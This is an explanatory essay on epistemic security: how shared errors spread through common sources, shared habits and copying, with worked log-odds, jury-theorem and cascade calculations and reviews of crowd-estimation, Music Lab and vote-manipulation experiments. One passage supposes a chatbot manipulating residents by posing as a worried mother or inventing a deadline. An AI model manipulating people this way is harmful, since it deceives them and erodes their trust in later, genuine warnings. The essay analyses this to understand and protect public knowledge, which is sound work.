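# Epistemic security: how shared errors of belief spread between people, and how far AI could shape opinion through them

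## What epistemic security means and where people's beliefs come from

People get most of their beliefs from others and never check them. A person knows her date of birth because her parents told her. She may believe that antibiotics do nothing for a cold and that her bank is solvent, and she could not establish either from her own observations. Trying would make little sense, since checking takes time, equipment and training, and even scientists take most of their own field on the word of colleagues. But she can choose whom to believe, so a society's knowledge depends heavily on whether its members trust people and institutions that deserve it.

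Epistemic security is a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes through which people produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Later work builds on this definition, which Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. They wrote it at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), together with the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

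The report came out in October 2020, when false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of COVID-19 were making it harder to organise a common response. Seger and colleagues cared about truth mainly because collective action depends on it. In their view, a democracy can deal with a pandemic or a failing bank only if enough people share a roughly correct understanding of what is happening and what would help.

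### The threats and the scenarios

Some of the threats the report lists involve an adversary, who spreads falsehoods on purpose. Cheap publishing gives a large audience both to an adversary and to what the report calls a "blunderer", who does similar harm by accident.

Other threats can arise without anyone intending harm. People have far more information than they had a generation ago but no more time to read it, so an important warning has to compete with everything else on the screen. This competition also tempts publishers to sacrifice some accuracy to make their work more gripping. Once an insular group treats a belief as a sign of membership, its members tend to reject even good information that contradicts it. Sources have also become hard to judge. Recommendation algorithms and text-generating software stand between readers and whoever first made a claim, so readers often cannot tell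 who that was or how they knew.

The researchers arrived at this list through workshops on imagined crises. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* describes six: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake-news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic campaign of ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction presented as truth. For each crisis, the participants mapped who could affect whom, marking hostile actors in red, those trying to contain the crisis in blue, the public and other affected groups in green, and points where somebody might usefully intervene in yellow.

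This is structured expert judgment, so a map can show that a chain of events is coherent but not how probable it is. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, writes that similar exercises anticipated the communication failures of the pandemic and something like the riots that followed an act of violence in Southport, England, in 2024. That is some evidence for the method, but the scenarios were broad, which makes a partial match easy to find, and the people reporting the match had run the exercises.

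### Why accurate content is not enough

GFMD's *Epistemic security*, part of a toolkit on media support, distinguishes information integrity, which concerns the quality of content, from epistemic security, which concerns the stability of the whole system through which a society comes to know things. Finding and removing false statements is therefore not enough to achieve epistemic security.

A 2019 rumour about Metro Bank, a British lender, shows the difference. False messages about the bank's stability spread on WhatsApp, and customers withdrew money although it was solvent. Seger points out that the rumour was credible because the bank's share price had in fact fallen. Someone fact-checking each claim would have had to pass that one. Customers lacked a quick way to find out whom to trust about the bank's health. The trouble in Southport began when officials were slow to release information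 about the attack, and invented stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap.

Epistemic security can also fail when people have good information but don't act on it. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* grants that in one respect the world is more secure than it has ever been, because science produces more useful knowledge and networks spread it further and faster. But an accurate flood warning, for example, doesn't help a household that ignores it because they distrust the sender.

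Later writers have extended the term in several directions. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), argues that epistemic security is a concern because societies need more of it than before to prepare for and respond to the risks they face. The argument does not depend on present conditions being especially dire, or on threats to epistemic security getting much worse. On this view, a society could become less safe even if its level of epistemic security stayed the same.

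*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, defines epistemic security as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". This is broader than the 2020 definition and moves the emphasis from fending off threats to general capacity. For that project, 30 experts worked through four new crisis scenarios in September 2025: a financial crash, a chemical attack falsely blamed on a minority, a legal system that can no longer verify its digital evidence, and a foreign power that uses its control of technology as leverage. *Epistemic security 2029* applies the idea to Britain's information "supply chains".

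Defence and foreign-policy writers also use the term. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*, from an Australian security think tank, applies it to public disputes involving Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Users post Grok's answers as proof when it suits them and accuse it of bias when it doesn't, and the argument shifts from what is true to who gets to define truth. According to *Europe's cognitive security* (Marsili, 2026), European Union policy is moving beyond countering disinformation towards the broader, related concept of cognitive security.

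Calling this "security" carries a risk, because a government that sets out to protect reliable information has to decide what is reliable, and it may decide in its own favour. GFMD wants independent oversight and expiry dates on special measures for this reason. Defining epistemic security by its processes reduces this risk somewhat, because a state can defend open courts, a free press and scientific replication without ruling on particular claims, although someone still has to decide which processes are good.

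### Three ways to be wrong about the same thing

Suppose a town's water company finds lead in the tap water and puts a notice through every door. Boiling water kills germs but does not remove lead, and it leaves the lead slightly more concentrated as some of the water steams away. A month later, many residents are boiling their water before drinking it.

Some people in the town misread the notice. One man overrates the danger and thinks he must not even shower, while a woman two streets away underrates it and thinks the warning concerns the next town. These errors are independent, meaning that knowing the direction of one would not help anyone guess the direction of the other.

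Some residents remember last summer, when the company found bacteria in the water and correctly told everyone to boil it. Each of them, thinking alone, relies on that memory and draws the same wrong conclusion. Their errors have a common cause, even though none of them persuaded the others.

One man would have read the notice correctly, but before he got to it his neighbour, a nurse, told him that boiling was enough. He tells his sister, who tells her colleagues. He got his error from another person and would not have made it on his own.

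Both the common memory and the nurse's advice produce shared error, a mistake that many people make in the same direction. Counting the people who boiled their water would not distinguish the two causes. That requires working out what would have happened without the contact. Without the nurse's advice, the residents who remember last summer would still have boiled their water, while the man, his sister and her colleagues would probably have got it right. In practice the two causes mix, since the nurse may have been thinking of last summer herself. Shared errors do a group more harm than other errors because they do not cancel out when people pool their judgments.

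### Adding up evidence with log-odds

How sure should a resident become when several neighbours tell her the same thing? Models of belief often answer such questions in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here −1.39. Zero stands for fifty-fifty, and a negative figure means that the claim is more likely false than true. The scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on it:

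log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose the resident initially gives a 20% probability to the claim that boiling removes lead, and three neighbours then tell her, one after another, that it does. She assumes that each is reporting a private impression, which is what that neighbour would conclude from their own evidence alone. She also assumes that such impressions have an accuracy, q, of 0.75, whether the claim is true or false. Each report is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it adds ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10, to her log-odds.

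| Neighbours heard | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% |
| One | 0.75 | −0.29 | 43% |
| Two | 2.25 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Three | 6.75 | 1.91 | 87% |

She ends up 87% sure of something false, even though her arithmetic is correct. Her mistake was assuming that the reports were independent. If all three neighbours were repeating what the nurse said, she had heard one piece of evidence three times and should have been only 43% sure.

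The scale also shows why the same evidence moves some people more than others. An addition of 1.10 takes someone from 50% to 75%, but someone already at 95% only to about 98%.

### Chatbots, persuasion and manipulation

A large language model is a computer program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers tune those numbers on an enormous body of text until the program predicts the next word well. Further training, partly on judgments of which answers are better, makes it follow instructions and answer questions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini lets people converse with a model of this kind, and can often search the web. In the town, thousands of residents might ask a chatbot the same question and get the same wrong answer, much as they all remembered the same summer. Or the chatbot could act more like the nurse, giving reasons and responding to objections one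 resident at a time.

Whether it persuades or manipulates is a separate question. Persuasion here means offering reasons that the listener can inspect, such as a laboratory result with the laboratory's name. Manipulation works by keeping her from inspecting the reasons, or by exploiting a weakness unrelated to the claim. A program manipulates the resident if it poses as a worried mother from the next street or invents a deadline to stop her from looking anything up.

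Whether someone is being manipulated doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. The nurse was honest when she persuaded her neighbour of something untrue. A health official who made up a story about a poisoned child to stop people drinking unsafe water would be manipulating them, even though the water really was unsafe. If people found out, they would have less trust in the next warning.

The hard cases lie in between. Someone who makes twenty technical claims in a minute gives reasons that the listener could check but won't. Someone who mentions only the true facts that favour one side, such as the falling share price that supported the rumour about Metro Bank, says nothing false. Both tactics work better when people have little attention to spare.

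### How many people now ask an AI system

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* is the broadest recent survey of the subject, covering Argentina, Australia, Japan, the United States and five European countries. Simon (2026) sets out the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. Figures for six of the nine countries go back to 2024, and the earlier figures for overall use come from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

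| Share of respondents, six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used it to get information in the last week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use it for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Many more people come across AI answers without looking for them. In the same survey, 57% said they had seen or used an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine during the previous week. The true share may be higher, because this figure counts only people who noticed.

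American figures are similar. About half of US adults ever use chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). About four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% get news from them (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI*, 2026). Shortly before the November midterms, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% had used a chatbot for information about the election.

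Chatbots have not replaced other sources of news either. In the Reuters Institute's wider survey of news habits, 10% of respondents worldwide used them for news each week, but only 1% called them their main source. Use is highest among young people (17% of the youngest group, compared with 5% of the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely, who presumably have other accounts to compare with the chatbots' answers.

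Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Some of this is selection, since people tend to avoid sources they distrust. Convenience was a more common reason for using AI than reliability, with 64% giving faster and easier answers as a main reason and only 21% saying that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

How often users check is less clear. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so somewhat under half of those users say they regularly look at the source. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate habits they are proud of.

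## Why shared errors do not cancel out

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting a crowd. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right and that voters' errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, the group's chance of choosing the correct answer rises toward certainty as the group grows.

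The chance that the majority is right rises quickly with the number of voters. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority among 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 voters about 98%. For the larger group to get it wrong, at least 51 people have to err when on average only about 40 would, and independent errors rarely exceed the average by that much. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

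Real voters seldom meet both conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Suppose, for example, that all the voters read the same newspaper. On four questions out of five its coverage is sound, and each reader is right 70% of the time. On the fifth the coverage is misleading, and each reader is right only 20% of the time. Each reader is still right 60% of the time overall, like Condorcet's voters. But the majority of 101 readers is right on only about 80% of questions, rather than the 98% expected of independent voters. Even a million readers would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong on the fifth question.

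### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Numerical estimates make it possible to calculate how much accuracy a crowd loses when its members err together. Suppose n residents estimate the concentration of lead in their tap water. Each person's error is the sum of a bias, b, which is the same for everyone, and a second part that varies across people and questions. This second part averages zero and has variance σ² (its average squared size). The error correlation, r, measures how closely it moves together in any two people.

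To get the variance of the group's average, add up the contributions of all the people and all the pairs, then divide by n². Each of the n people contributes σ², and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs contributes rσ²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n−1)r] ÷ n

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n, so it shrinks towards nothing as the group grows. To find the effective number of judges, ask how many independent people would have an average with the same variance as this group's. The answer is:

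effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n−1)r]

| People in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.01 between people's errors is too weak for anyone to notice by comparing two people, yet it makes 1,000 people equivalent to only about 91 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about five. This effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, so once a group is large enough, finding people who err differently is much more useful than finding more people.

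The bias is even worse, because it doesn't shrink at all as the group grows. The expected squared error of the group's average is b² plus the variance above, and b² doesn't depend on n. If people tend to guess 5 units too low, the average of a million guesses will also be about 5 units too low.

For example, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions about Switzerland. Before any student had seen another's answer, most were already wrong in the same direction. The median answer was too low on all six questions, though by less than 1% on one. The border between Switzerland and Italy, for instance, is 734 kilometres long, and the median guess was 300.

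### Three routes to a shared error

People can come to share an error by relying on the same evidence. The newspaper's readers did this, and so did the residents who remembered last summer's bacteria. Consulting a second source with its own way of finding out, such as an independent laboratory, would add much more than asking more of these readers or residents.

People can also make the same errors because they share habits of mind, even if they have seen different evidence. Many of the Zurich students, for example, had trouble choosing the right order of magnitude. When people share a habit, a message that misleads one of them will tend to mislead others. A manipulator can therefore try out 20 versions of a false story on a few hundred people and send the most convincing one to millions. If people's errors were independent, this trial would reveal little, because the version that fooled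 the most people in it would be no more likely than the others to fool anyone else. Honest communicators can test their messages in the same way. If the water company had tried out its notice on 20 residents, it would probably have discovered that people thought boiling would help.

The remaining route is copying, as with the nurse's neighbour. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), the sociologist Joshua Becker explains how copying differs statistically from sharing a source. If two people only read the same newspaper, an analyst who knows what it printed can treat their remaining errors as independent. Once people influence each other, the analyst also needs to know who listened to whom. Two groups of identical people with identical evidence can then reach different beliefs. In the extreme case, an information cascade,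 people follow those before them regardless of their own evidence.

The formula for the effective number of judges uses r regardless of how their errors became correlated, and it applies equally to AI models with correlated errors. The cause of the correlation does matter when trying to reduce it. Keeping people apart while they make up their minds prevents copying, but it doesn't help if they all read the same misleading newspaper.

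### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Copying should reduce a crowd's accuracy if it spreads errors, but it could also spread good answers. Experiments on this question rely on an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

error of the group's average = average error of the individuals − diversity

Here "error" means squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so its error is 100. Their individual errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The diversity is 900. The two then discuss their guesses and revise them to 100 and 120. Their average is still 110, so the group's estimate is no more accurate. But the average individual error has fallen from 1,000 to 200, and diversity has fallen from 900 to 100.

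Lorenz and colleagues studied real groups, dividing 144 students into 12 sessions of 12 and seating them in separate cubicles. Each student answered six questions, each five times in a row. On two questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers. On two more they saw the group's average from the previous round, and on the last two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers paid up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each estimate close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with others.

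When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged strongly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. If 12 estimates are ranked from lowest to highest, the truth should ideally fall between the sixth and seventh, but seeing other answers shifted it about one place further from the middle. These students also became more confident than those who had revised their answers alone.

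*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) challenged the conclusion that social influence makes a crowd's estimates worse. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph wearing hats. Everyone answered three times. Of the participants, 1,040 were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of their contacts between rounds. The other 320 revised their answers alone. Half of the networks were decentralized, and each person in them had four contacts. In the other half, which were centralized, one person was connected to everybody and the other 39 saw only that person's answer.

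In the decentralized networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich. But average individual error also fell, by 23%, and the group's average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks. The table shows how far the group's average was from the truth, in standard deviations of the first answers.

| Condition | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
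| Centralized, central person pulling towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralized, central person pulling away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Revising alone | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The decentralized groups improved because people further from the truth changed their answers more, which moved the group's average towards the more accurate answers. This was true even among people whose first answers were equally far from those of their contacts. In the centralized networks, the outcome depended mostly on what the central person thought. It would have been hard to pick an accurate central person in advance, since people who did well on one question were hardly more likely than others to do well on the next.

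### Reconciling the two experiments

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Zurich, diversity fell while the group's error stayed about the same, which implies, by the diversity prediction theorem, that the average student became more accurate. Becker reports that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. The exchange in Lorenz and colleagues' study therefore helped individual students on average without reliably improving the crowd's average estimate.

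Becker and colleagues calculate that the Zurich experiment, with groups of only 12, had less than an even chance of detecting an improvement in the group's average like the one they found. Lorenz and colleagues did see the group's error fall slightly. Their explanation is that a few students made enormous guesses, which pulled the arithmetic mean far above most of the answers. Since most answers were too low, seeing this mean nudged people upwards, towards the truth. On questions where people tend to guess too high, the same nudge would have moved them further from it.

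The group-level improvement is also unreliable. Becker ran a second experiment for his dissertation, this time on financial forecasts, and the groups converged on the average of their first answers. Individuals again became more accurate, but the group average did not.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these, and found that the best network depends on what people think before they communicate. When first guesses cluster fairly evenly around a middle value, groups do better if everyone has a similar amount of influence. When a few guesses are extremely high, they dominate a simple average, and giving one person extra influence can help, since a person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them. Burton et al. (2024),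 in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, tested algorithms that change who communicates with whom. The algorithms could make groups more accurate without being given the right answer, but the effect again depended on the first guesses.

The benefit to individuals is more dependable. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) reanalysed 2,236 trials from six experiments, again including these two. Estimates drew closer together in 90% of the trials. In most conditions, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average had become less accurate. The exception was in centralized networks whose average got worse, where people who changed their answers did no better than chance.

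These findings come from people who exchanged numbers, or sometimes discussed them, with every reason to be accurate and nobody trying to deceive them. The findings show that copying isn't harmful in itself, but it does make agreement harder for an outsider to interpret. Before people communicate, an observer can see from the wide spread of answers that the average may be far off. Afterwards the spread is much smaller, but the average may be just as wrong. An observer who takes the agreement for independent confirmation will be too confident, like the resident who heard the same claim from three neighbours.

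### Telling contagion from clustering

Outside the laboratory, it is often impossible to tell whether people copied each other at all. Friends tend to believe similar things, and each of the three routes could explain why. Friends may copy each other's beliefs, which is called contagion. People also choose friends who resemble them, a tendency that sociologists call homophily, and this brings together people with similar habits of mind. Friends also often live in the same place and hear the same news, so they have the same evidence.

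Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with the question parents ask, "Would you jump off a bridge if your friend did?" Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Both might jump because they are thrill-seekers, who became friends through a shared love of roller coasters. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing. The cause matters because holding Joey back would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian were following him.

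Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data alone generally cannot separate contagion from homophily when the similarity rests on a trait nobody has measured. Suppose people who are inclined to distrust officials tend to befriend each other. If Joey shared a rumour about the water company last week, he is probably one of these people. His friend Ian probably is too, which makes Ian more likely to share the rumour this week. Joey's post then predicts Ian's, even if Ian never saw what Joey posted. Knowing who posted first doesn't solve this, and neither does adding each person's earlier posts to the analysis.

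Other researchers had hoped to avoid the problem by studying one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should flow mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared environment should affect both equally. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in 2007 when they reported that obesity appeared to spread through a social network. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anyone and found that the same asymmetry could still appear. This happens if people named as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait from the people who name them.

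In 2009, Sinan Aral and colleagues studied how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network, to measure how much of the spread was due to contagion and how much to homophily. Using 46 measured characteristics, they matched users who had a friend on the service with similar users who did not, and compared how many in each group later adopted it. They attributed more than half of the apparent contagion to homophily. Shalizi and Thomas point out that the remainder may still include some homophily, because matching can only remove similarities that someone has measured. The remainder is therefore better treated as an upper limit on contagion than as an estimate of it, at least where the unmeasured similarities push friends in the same direction.

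Researchers can better separate influence from similarity by measuring the traits that lead people to become friends, or those that lead them to adopt the belief, if they know what those traits are. They can also compare a person's friend with a stranger who is equally similar to that person, and attribute any extra resemblance between the friends to influence. The most reliable approach is to decide at random who sees whose opinion, as Becker and colleagues did. Random assignment prevents people from choosing contacts who resemble them, but it also means they see the opinions of strangers instead of the friends and neighbours they would normally listen to.

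## Copying earlier judgments: information cascades

Participants in the estimation experiments exchanged numbers, which reveal fairly precisely what someone thinks. In everyday life, people often see only a vote, a share or a purchase. When they can see what others chose but not how good the reasons were, copying can lead to an information cascade, in which people follow those before them regardless of their own evidence.

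*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of information cascades. Everyone in the model is honest, reasons perfectly and wants only to be right. The crowd still often ends up wrong, and adding more people does not help.

### One judgment after another

Suppose a false rumour goes round the town that the water company has hidden a second set of test results. Every resident starts out giving it a 50% chance of being true. They post "true" or "false" in a neighbourhood thread, one after another. Each has a private impression that is right with probability q = 0.7, independently of everyone else's. They can see the earlier posts but not the impressions behind them. One impression raises or lowers the log-odds that the rumour is true by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

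Ana posts first, so she has only her own impression to go on. It is wrong, and she posts "true". Ben can work out Ana's impression from her post, and since his own is also wrong, he agrees with her. Carla's impression is right, but it is outnumbered two to one, so she posts "true" as well.

| Resident | Log-odds from earlier posts | Own impression | Total | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +0.85 | +0.85 | "True" |
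| Ben | +0.85 | +0.85 | +1.69 | "True" |
| Carla | +1.69 | −0.85 | +0.85 | "True" |
| Dev | +1.69 | −0.85 | +0.85 | "True" |

Dev realises that Carla would have posted "true" whatever her impression was, so he learns nothing from her post. That leaves him in the same position she was in, so he also posts "true" whatever his own impression, as does everyone after him.

If Ben's impression had been "false", it would have balanced Ana's post. Assuming people go with their own evidence in a tie, Ben would have posted "false". The two posts would then have cancelled out, and Carla would have been in the same position as Ana.

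To find how often a queue ends up in a wrong cascade, take the residents in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability q², here 49%, and both are wrong with probability (1−q)², here 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree and the next pair starts afresh. The cascade begins with the first pair to agree, so:

chance of a wrong cascade = (1−q)² ÷ [q² + (1−q)²]

At q = 0.7 this is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. The formula does not include the length of the queue, because nothing after the first agreeing pair affects the result. There is a 93% chance that such a pair has started a cascade by the sixth post.

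The result depends somewhat on what people do in a tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%. Ben sometimes agrees with Ana only because of the coin, and this starts a cascade based on her impression alone. If people in Ben's position always defer, everyone copies Ana and the crowd is wrong 30% of the time.

### Why a thousand posts carry the evidence of two

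Carla would have posted "true" whether the rumour was true or false. Her post has a probability of 1 in both cases, so it adds ln(1 ÷ 1) = 0 to the evidence. Every later post also adds zero, so the thread's combined evidence stays at 1.69, the value of two impressions.

A newcomer who understands this will be 84% confident in the thread's verdict, whether it has three posts or 3,000. If he mistakes 1,000 posts for 1,000 independent impressions, he will be practically certain, with log-odds of about 847. People have the missing evidence but keep it to themselves. If 101 residents had written down their impressions before looking at the thread, the majority would have been wrong on only about one such question in 77,000.

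The model assumes that each judgment carries less information than the evidence behind it. Carla can't post "true, but my own impression was the opposite". If residents could report their impressions as well as their verdicts, every post would add evidence, and residents would eventually correct an early mistake if the queue were long enough.

Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992, in which people choose from a continuous range of options. People can still herd on a wrong option, but Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this happens because only the exactly correct choice is rewarded. When near misses are also rewarded, people adjust their choices slightly to fit their own evidence, others can infer that evidence from the adjustments, and behaviour generally converges on the right answer. Cascades are therefore a greater danger with likes, shares and yes-or-no votes than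 with numerical estimates.

### How one public fact can break a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a single new finding can break it. Suppose that a thousand residents have posted "true", and a local journalist then publishes a finding that counts against the rumour as strongly as one private impression would. The public evidence falls from 1.69 to 0.85. The next resident whose own impression is "false" now finds the evidence evenly balanced and goes with that impression, so posts start to reveal private impressions again. A wrong cascade then has a 59% chance of being replaced by a correct one. A correct cascade interrupted by a misleading finding has a 95% chance of recovering.

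If people break ties by tossing a coin, even weaker evidence is enough, because everyone knows that Ben's agreement may have come from a coin toss. Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated the effect of occasional public evidence on a queue of 1,000 people with q = 0.75. With no public evidence, the queue was in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public fact per 1,000 people raised this to 86%, and an average of ten raised it to 98%.

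A possible example of a broken cascade comes from a village in New Mexico, where growers began planting a new hybrid maize after 1945. By 1947, 60% had adopted it, but two years later only 3% were still using it. The villagers had decided that it tasted worse. They could find that out by eating it, so ordinary experience explains the reversal at least as well as a broken cascade does.

Real herds may also be harder to break up than the model implies. In one laboratory experiment, some players had better information than the people before them and should have gone against the herd, but there was strong evidence that they followed it anyway.

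### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the classic laboratory test of information cascades in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark balls and one light ball. They chose an urn at random, and six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each draw therefore indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough to start one.

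Many economists have since run versions of this game. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments and found that players rely too much on their own evidence. Players should go against their evidence whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right, but on average they did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When following others would have paid better, most players still went with their own evidence.

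*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) confirmed the bias but found it smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of private signals from the draws in each experiment, although the experimenters had told players the true figure. Using the true figures and largely the same data (30,683 decisions), Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. Players went against their own signal once the probability that it was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in Weizsäcker's analysis. In the cases where they should have followed others, they still earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned.

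In the thread about the water company, Carla faces a 70% chance that her own impression is wrong, which is only just above either threshold. Many real people in her place would still post "false". They would be wrong more often than if they copied the earlier posts, but they would give everyone after them new evidence. Real cascades should therefore start later than those among the model's perfectly rational people, and rest on better evidence.

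This reasoning is unusually easy in the laboratory games. Unlike a newcomer to a real thread, players know how reliable everyone's signals are and the order in which people chose.

### Songs and comments

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that early choices changed the outcome, because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running eight copies of the same music market. Their experiment, known as Music Lab, had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, who could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of the eight copies, or "worlds", which all started with zero downloads. These participants also saw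 how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Watts, quoted in Cornell Alumni Magazine, mentions a song that came first in one world and fortieth in another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen.

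Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, where the songs appeared in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Part of that increase may come from people starting at the top of the list. Salganik and colleagues note that their results resemble an information cascade but are not identical to one. Listeners could hear each song for themselves, and there was no correct choice of song.

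In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers showed listeners the songs' true popularity in reverse, with the least popular at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers an explanation for such recoveries. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, their choices give the next people a reason to do the same, and the better option can take the lead even if only a small minority chose it at first.

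In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) manipulated votes on a live website where users discussed news. Over five months they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a false up-vote or down-vote and left others alone. A false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. A false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but other users also corrected it with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out in the long run.

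A false vote could raise ratings by changing people's opinions or by attracting voters who were positive already. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could partly separate these two effects because they observed the same users many times. The false votes attracted more voters, but the team found little evidence that these were different kinds of people. Users also voted more positively than they otherwise would have, so changed opinions were at least part of the effect.

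MIT News reports that the herding appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. In the same article, Watts suggested that users may have corrected down-votes because the site had a generally positive culture, in which case another site might show a different pattern. Still, the experiment shows how little effort it could take to start a herd, which matters when one operator controls many fake accounts.

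### Adding an AI label that everyone sees

Platforms increasingly attach AI-generated labels to news stories, rating whether they are likely to be accurate. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a label to the cascade model. Everyone sees the same label, so it counts as only one piece of evidence, but it is available before anyone has posted.

Let the label's accuracy be a. Its worth in private impressions is:

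ln(a ÷ (1−a)) ÷ ln(q ÷ (1−q))

With q = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the label has log-odds of 1.39 and an impression has 0.85, so the label counts as much as about 1.6 impressions. If the label reads "true" and Ana's impression is "false", she follows the label. Ben knows she would have followed it whatever her impression, so he learns nothing from her post and follows the label too, as does everybody after him. This happens whenever a is greater than q, or when the two are equal and people settle ties in the label's favour.

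The crowd is then right exactly when the label is right, which is 80% of the time, however many people respond. Their replies don't reflect their own impressions. If 101 residents had answered independently, the majority would almost never have been wrong. An outsider who sees a thousand people agree with the label has no more evidence than the label alone provides.

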